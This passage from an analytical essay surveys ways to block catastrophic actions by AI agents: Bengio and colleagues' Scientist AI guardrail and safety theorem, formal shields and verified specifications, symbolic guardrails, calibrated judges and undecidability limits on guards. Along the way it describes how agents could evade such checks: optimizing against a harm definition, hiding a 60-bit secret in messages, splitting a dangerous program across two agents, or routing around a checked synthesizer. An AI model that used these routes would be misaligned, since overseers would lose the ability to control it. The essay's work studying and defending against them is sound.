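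The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, and the guardrail relies on these forecasts. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability *p* of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a set threshold. This scale is sensitive to small risks. Going from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by 0.69, the same as going from 50% to 67%.

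In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

A blocker could make the same comparison between running an agent's action and using the fallback. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI this way to check other AI systems' actions and block harmful ones. The comparison assumes the fallback is safe, so cases where refusing is dangerous need separate analysis.

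The approach could also avoid a regress in which each judge needs a stronger judge to oversee it. A predictor without goals would have none that misleading people could serve, so it could be as capable as the agent and still be trustworthy. The developers would have to show that training produces such a predictor.

### The safety theorem

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the target. At every stage of training:

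P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

The proof is short, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking R and C are small. The argument for a small R covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. In one example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

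Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and they might well not be. If a single misconception, such as that flattery is harmless, produced all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous Predictors could be close to one in 100. Training would penalize the misconception if the data contradicted it, but R measures how common it is before training.

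The theorem assumes a limit on C instead of deriving one. C is plausibly small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it shouldn't directly favor dangerous Predictors. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

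The safety case also assumes that an ideal Predictor is safe over its whole period of use. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the total increase of 10 would turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%.

The restriction to harms that require many errors is a serious limitation for a blocker, because one wrong approval would be enough to let through the database engine that slowly corrupts patient records or the software change that brings down the grid.

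### Whether the predictor can recognize the harm

Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. These exclusions are reasonable in a paper about hidden goals, but a blocker has to avoid honest mistakes about catastrophic actions.

The definition of "dangerous" also misses harms that the data don't reveal, because it measures harm by the ideal posterior rather than by what actually happens. Suppose a new chemical damages the ozone layer, but nothing in the data suggests this. The ideal posterior would give the damage a low probability, so a Predictor that allowed the chemical would not count as dangerous. Human Intervention RL had a similar problem because it defined catastrophes by the overseer's judgment. The posterior is a better standard,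 since it uses all the evidence in the dataset and should be uncertain when there is little evidence.

A good predictor would solve the problem for some catastrophes that an overseer can't recognize from the action alone. The overseer of the power grid can recognize a blackout but can't trace how a software change would cause one. A predictor with an accurate model of the grid could trace this, so the overseer would only have to judge the predicted outcome.

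Estimating harm would be harder if the agent knew something that wasn't in the predictor's data. For example, the agent might have tested the grid last night and found a weak point. The blocker would then need access to the agent's observations as well as its proposed action.

The predictor would not have enough computation to detect the disguised 60-bit secret. The data determine whether a string hides such a secret, so the ideal posterior would give the right answer. A real predictor can't try every candidate, so it should report uncertainty, and the blocker would still need a rule for actions that nobody can judge.

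An agent can also search for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. The theorem covers only errors that arise in training, not inputs chosen to cause errors.

The proposal still needs testing. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is building the system step by step and evaluating each component at increasing scales. The safety paper leaves the main empirical tests to future work. It describes what a method for sorting facts from claims must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In the driving, shopping and bandit experiments, the designers could state the harm exactly, which is often impossible outside a simulator.

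Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the system's designers. One example of harm they give is an AI system meaningfully reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. The designers can write the definition in ordinary language, and the Predictor can account for several interpretations of it, so that a plausible harmful reading raises the estimated risk. But Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the right definition is very difficult, and that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

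They argue that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and not the Predictor's training. But when the guardrail blocks another agent's actions, that agent may be optimizing against the definition. If the definition covers only blackouts that affect at least a million people, the guardrail will allow a profitable plan that cuts power to 900,000.

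## Defining catastrophe in a formal specification

An agent can get past a precise limit of one million people losing power with a plan that cuts power to 900,000. But if developers state the forbidden outcome precisely enough, an ordinary program can check each action against it, and no overseer has to judge the action. Premise 1 then fails, because the overseer judges the rule once, in advance. An agent gains nothing by proposing a cleverer action, provided the program can determine how the action affects the quantities in the rule.

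### A shield for patient records

A shield is a blocker that uses a model of the agent's surroundings to work out which actions to remove. Suppose a software agent looks after a hospital's patient records, which the hospital keeps as several copies on separate disks. The state is the number of copies, and the forbidden state is zero. The agent can delete a copy, make a copy, or do work that doesn't affect the copies. After each action, at most one disk may fail, destroying its copy.

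The shield calculates the fewest copies that could remain after each action and blocks the action if the answer is zero:

| Copies now | Delete one | Do other work | Make a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Allowed (1 could remain) | Allowed (2) | Allowed (3) |
| 2 | Blocked (0) | Allowed (1) | Allowed (2) |
| 1 | Blocked (0) | Blocked (0) | Allowed (1) |

With two copies left, the shield already blocks a deletion that would be harmless if no disk failed. With one left, the only action it allows is making another copy.

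The shield also has to exclude dead ends, which are states where a catastrophe could follow whatever the agent did next. If the agent couldn't make copies, a single copy would be a dead end, since a disk failure could destroy it. The shield would add that state to the forbidden ones and repeat the calculation, which would rule out two copies, then three. Once every state was ruled out, the developers would know that no shield could protect the records with this equipment.

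The shield treats a deletion like any other even when it is one step in a plan that nobody could follow. Its guarantee holds only if the developers described the disks correctly and forbade the right outcome, and the shield can't check either. If two disks can fail at once, two copies aren't enough. The database engine that slowly corrupts patient records wouldn't violate the specification, because all three copies would still be in place, even though their contents would be wrong.

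### Checking a proof without understanding it

A shield can check every state only when there are few of them. For larger systems, the agent could supply a proof that its action satisfies the specification, and the blocker would check the proof, which is much easier than producing it. A proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), so people can inspect the checker and rely on it to check the proof.

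Suppose an AI system writes several hundred mathematics manuscripts, and half of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A reader can rely on a result with a Lean proof without following the argument, as long as they trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other manuscripts could contain errors that only an expert reader would find, so someone has to judge them one by one, as with an agent's ordinary proposals.

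Some software allows similar proofs. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a proponent of the approach, describes a trained model that had learned to add numbers in some unknown way. An automated tool turned what the model had learned into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and a blocker needs results about systems such as power grids and hospitals.

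### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose bringing the outside world into the proof. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

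In the hospital example, the assumption about disks is part of the world model, "never zero copies" is the specification, and the program that fills in the table is the verifier. Bayesian bounds on harm also belong to this family.

A world model for a power grid would have to include the people who use electricity, whose behavior nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model instead list a set of possible behaviors and that the verifier check every one. A software change would then pass only if the grid stays up under every pattern of demand in the set.

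"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models proven consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. A blocker only has to rule out catastrophes, so it could use a specification between these extremes, such as a handwritten rule about one limited property.

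The guarantee can't be better than the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this gives about 37% if ε is one in 1,000 and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore have a self-driving car check while driving whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules.

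### Whether anyone can define harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to write down what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can often use a measurable stand-in, such as the number of copies of the records. But a stand-in that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once an agent optimizes against it. The specification therefore has to be more accurate for agents that are better at planning.

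Some harms don't seem to have a usable stand-in. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so a rule against false statements would miss it. The developer also can't know in advance who will see a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies. Developers can write a conservative specification that forbids more than it needs to, for example by requiring that the AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This has the same drawback as default-deny blocking. Developers can also write the rule in formal logic but use a neural network to detect when a human concept such as "injury" applies. That brings back a learned classifier, along with any blind spots in its labels.

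Two other replies are more useful for a blocker. The first is that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write a formal definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera, but engineers can define a collision. The second is that AI systems could search for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. The overseer would then choose between two described outcomes, such as three intact copies and three corrupted ones, which is much easier than judging the database engine that produced them. But this works only for outcomes that the search describes.

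### Whether the model matches the world

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody can prove that the symbols match the world. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

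Models of the worst catastrophes would be much harder to build. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of one brain by 2024. Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesizer would not establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

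Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is more favorable to the methods and wants researchers to pursue them alongside other approaches, but he thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They add that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but neither makes the guarantee strong. For example, a blocker whose world model is realistically uncertain about viruses might have to refuse every new DNA sequence.

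Another argument is that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because carrying out one attack takes less knowledge than ruling out every possible attack.

A better answer, from a comment under Dickson's essay, is that he attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one he quotes. One near-term goal that Dalrymple and colleagues list is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Given a list of those pathogens, the machine can check each order against it without anyone having to simulate a human body. But it would still make a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list.

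Two works from 2026 suggest that the larger problem remains open. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* argues that agents should learn world models that programs can analyze formally and correct as the agent gains experience. It cites research in which a learned model's error could be measured, which could help developers quantify ε, but it presents the full system as a vision. Yu's review, *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a model safe to use, because mistakes in what the system observes, remembers or executes can also lead to unsafe decisions.

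### What simple rules already enforce

Developers don't need a model of the world if the rule concerns only what an agent asks its tools to do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) studies such rules, which it calls symbolic guardrails. Each is a piece of ordinary code that checks a condition before a tool runs. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer.

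The researchers collected the safety and security requirements for three agents and asked which ones code could enforce. The answer was 93 of 126, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. They then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. These are the results with GPT-5 as the underlying model:

| Agent | Requirements that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed without and with guardrails |
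|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% and 70% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% and 72% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% and 67% |

The agents violated these rules even though their instructions stated them. With the guardrails on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the guardrail code also defined what counted as a violation. The more informative result is that all three agents completed more tasks, although the airline agent's gain could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try something else, whereas an unguarded one finishes with the wrong result.

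Some requirements were hard to enforce, such as not inventing information, or not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Developers could replace the compensation requirement with a rule that the customer must reply with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that rule, but customers who ask in other words would be turned away.

Most of the rules behind the 74% concern ordinary mistakes like improper refunds, and a language model wrote the medical ones, so the figure does not measure the share of catastrophes that code can prevent. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% had no stated rules for the agent. Only five had checkable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules, though those agents can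 take the widest range of catastrophic actions.

### Rules that need a judge

Whether code can enforce a rule depends partly on the form of the rule. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. An automaton, a simple program that stores a few values and updates them after every action, checks each action before the assistant takes it. The automaton can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. It can also stop all messages after the user withdraws access. But it can't determine on its own whether an email contains personal information. That requires a judge, such as a language model, which can be wrong.

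Ray proves that when actions can't be undone, an automaton can enforce a rule without ever blocking a permitted action only under two conditions. Every violation must happen at some definite point, and the automaton must be able to recognize which histories are still permitted. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent makes the payment, the confirmation may still come, and afterward it is too late to block the payment. This is a more exact statement of the difficulty with omissions. Developers can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

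For a rule that needs a judge, developers can calibrate the judge on known violations. The judge scores each one, and the developers set the blocking threshold low enough that few would get through. To keep the probability of an unsafe run of *H* actions below δ, they limit the chance of missing any given violation to

δ / H

For 50 actions and a limit of 5%, this is 0.1% per violation.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the known violations and the ones the agent later proposes must be like draws from the same shuffled pool. Unrecognizable catastrophes break this assumption because people can't label them for the calibration data. Rare catastrophes are also a problem because, with *n* known violations, the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Certifying a rate of one in a million therefore takes about a million examples.

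Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 harmful ones, calibrating on half of the data at a time. With the miss rate limited to 5%, every judge had to block everything, because 17 or 18 harmful examples are too few to certify a rate that low. With a 10% limit, a judge based on the Gemma-2-9B model missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. If an attacker can alter what the judge reads, the guarantee weakens by as much as the alteration can raise the miss rate.

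Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In 949 test runs, one judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls and lowered the share of completed tasks from 25% to 18%. On 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this judge and 5 succeeded only with it. Developers therefore can't predict how a blocker will perform from recordings of an agent running without one.

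### What undecidability rules out

Many agents can write and run their own programs, which makes it much harder to tell what an action will do. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) call a program dangerous if it behaves exactly like a known dangerous program, even if its code is different. They prove that no guard can block all such programs without also blocking others.

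Suppose, for example, that a program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and wipes a disk if it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists. A guard that could reliably determine whether to block this program would have to settle the question. More generally, a program can do any calculation first and cause harm only if the calculation finishes. A perfect guard could therefore be used to determine whether any calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

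A list of forbidden programs fails because there are infinitely many ways to write each one. A list of permitted tools also fails if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

Because real computers have limited memory and time, the question is answerable in principle but often not in practice. If an agent's memory holds *L* entries with values from 0 to *B*, Franco and Gershenson calculate that a check may have to follow the agent for up to (*B* + 3)ᴸ steps. For 100 entries with values up to 97, that is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. In the worst case, reading the agent's code doesn't avoid this difficulty. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that verifying the meaning of its own output is intractable for a system, even in simplified forms of the problem.

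Checking each agent separately can miss dangers that arise when agents act together. In an example from Franco and Gershenson, two agents are each safe alone, but a message from one triggers a dangerous action by the other. A dangerous program can also be split between two agents, so that a monitor watching either one sees only a harmless part.

These results rule out a perfect guard, but a catastrophe blocker can accept false alarms, for instance by allowing only programs that come with a proof of safety. Franco and Gershenson also prove that any such method will reject some safe programs, which reduces usefulness but not safety. They say their work doesn't show that safe agents are impossible to build.

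Developers can also restrict the language in which the agent acts. If the hospital's agent can choose only among "delete", "copy" and a few other commands with known effects, the shield can check every choice. The agent might also run programs, as long as every deletion has to go through a storage service that the shield controls. The shield then doesn't have to predict whether a program will try to delete the last copy, because it can refuse the deletion when the request arrives. With this safeguard, the program that searches for an unusual even number could run safely.

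### Catastrophes with a step that a program can check

A specification is most useful when every route to a catastrophe passes through a step that a program can detect and block. The overseer then needs to know about the catastrophe and that step, but doesn't have to understand the plan that leads to them.

| Catastrophe | Step it requires | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all patient records | Removing the last copy | The number of copies in protected storage |
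| Theft of money from many accounts | Transfers out of the accounts | The amount, the recipient and the daily total |
| Manufacture of a listed pathogen from synthetic DNA | An order to a synthesizer | Whether the sequence is on the list |
| Damage from a chemical that everyone believes is safe | Making and releasing the chemical | Only whether the chemical is new |
| Manipulation through true but misleading messages | Sending messages | Nothing that separates these messages from others |

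In the first three cases, a check that covers every route can stop an agent from completing the catastrophe, even if the agent is far more capable than its overseer. Covering every route is hard, because an agent could place its order with a laboratory whose synthesizer has no check, or persuade a person to carry out the step. A rule limiting which addresses an agent can reach is easy to state, but the barrier around the agents that broke into Hugging Face failed.

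The last two cases also have necessary steps, but harmless work requires the same steps. Chlorofluorocarbons reached the atmosphere after being manufactured and sold, as all useful refrigerants are, and a message hiding a 60-bit secret goes out through the same channel as any other message. A program could prevent these catastrophes only by blocking all new chemicals or all outgoing messages.
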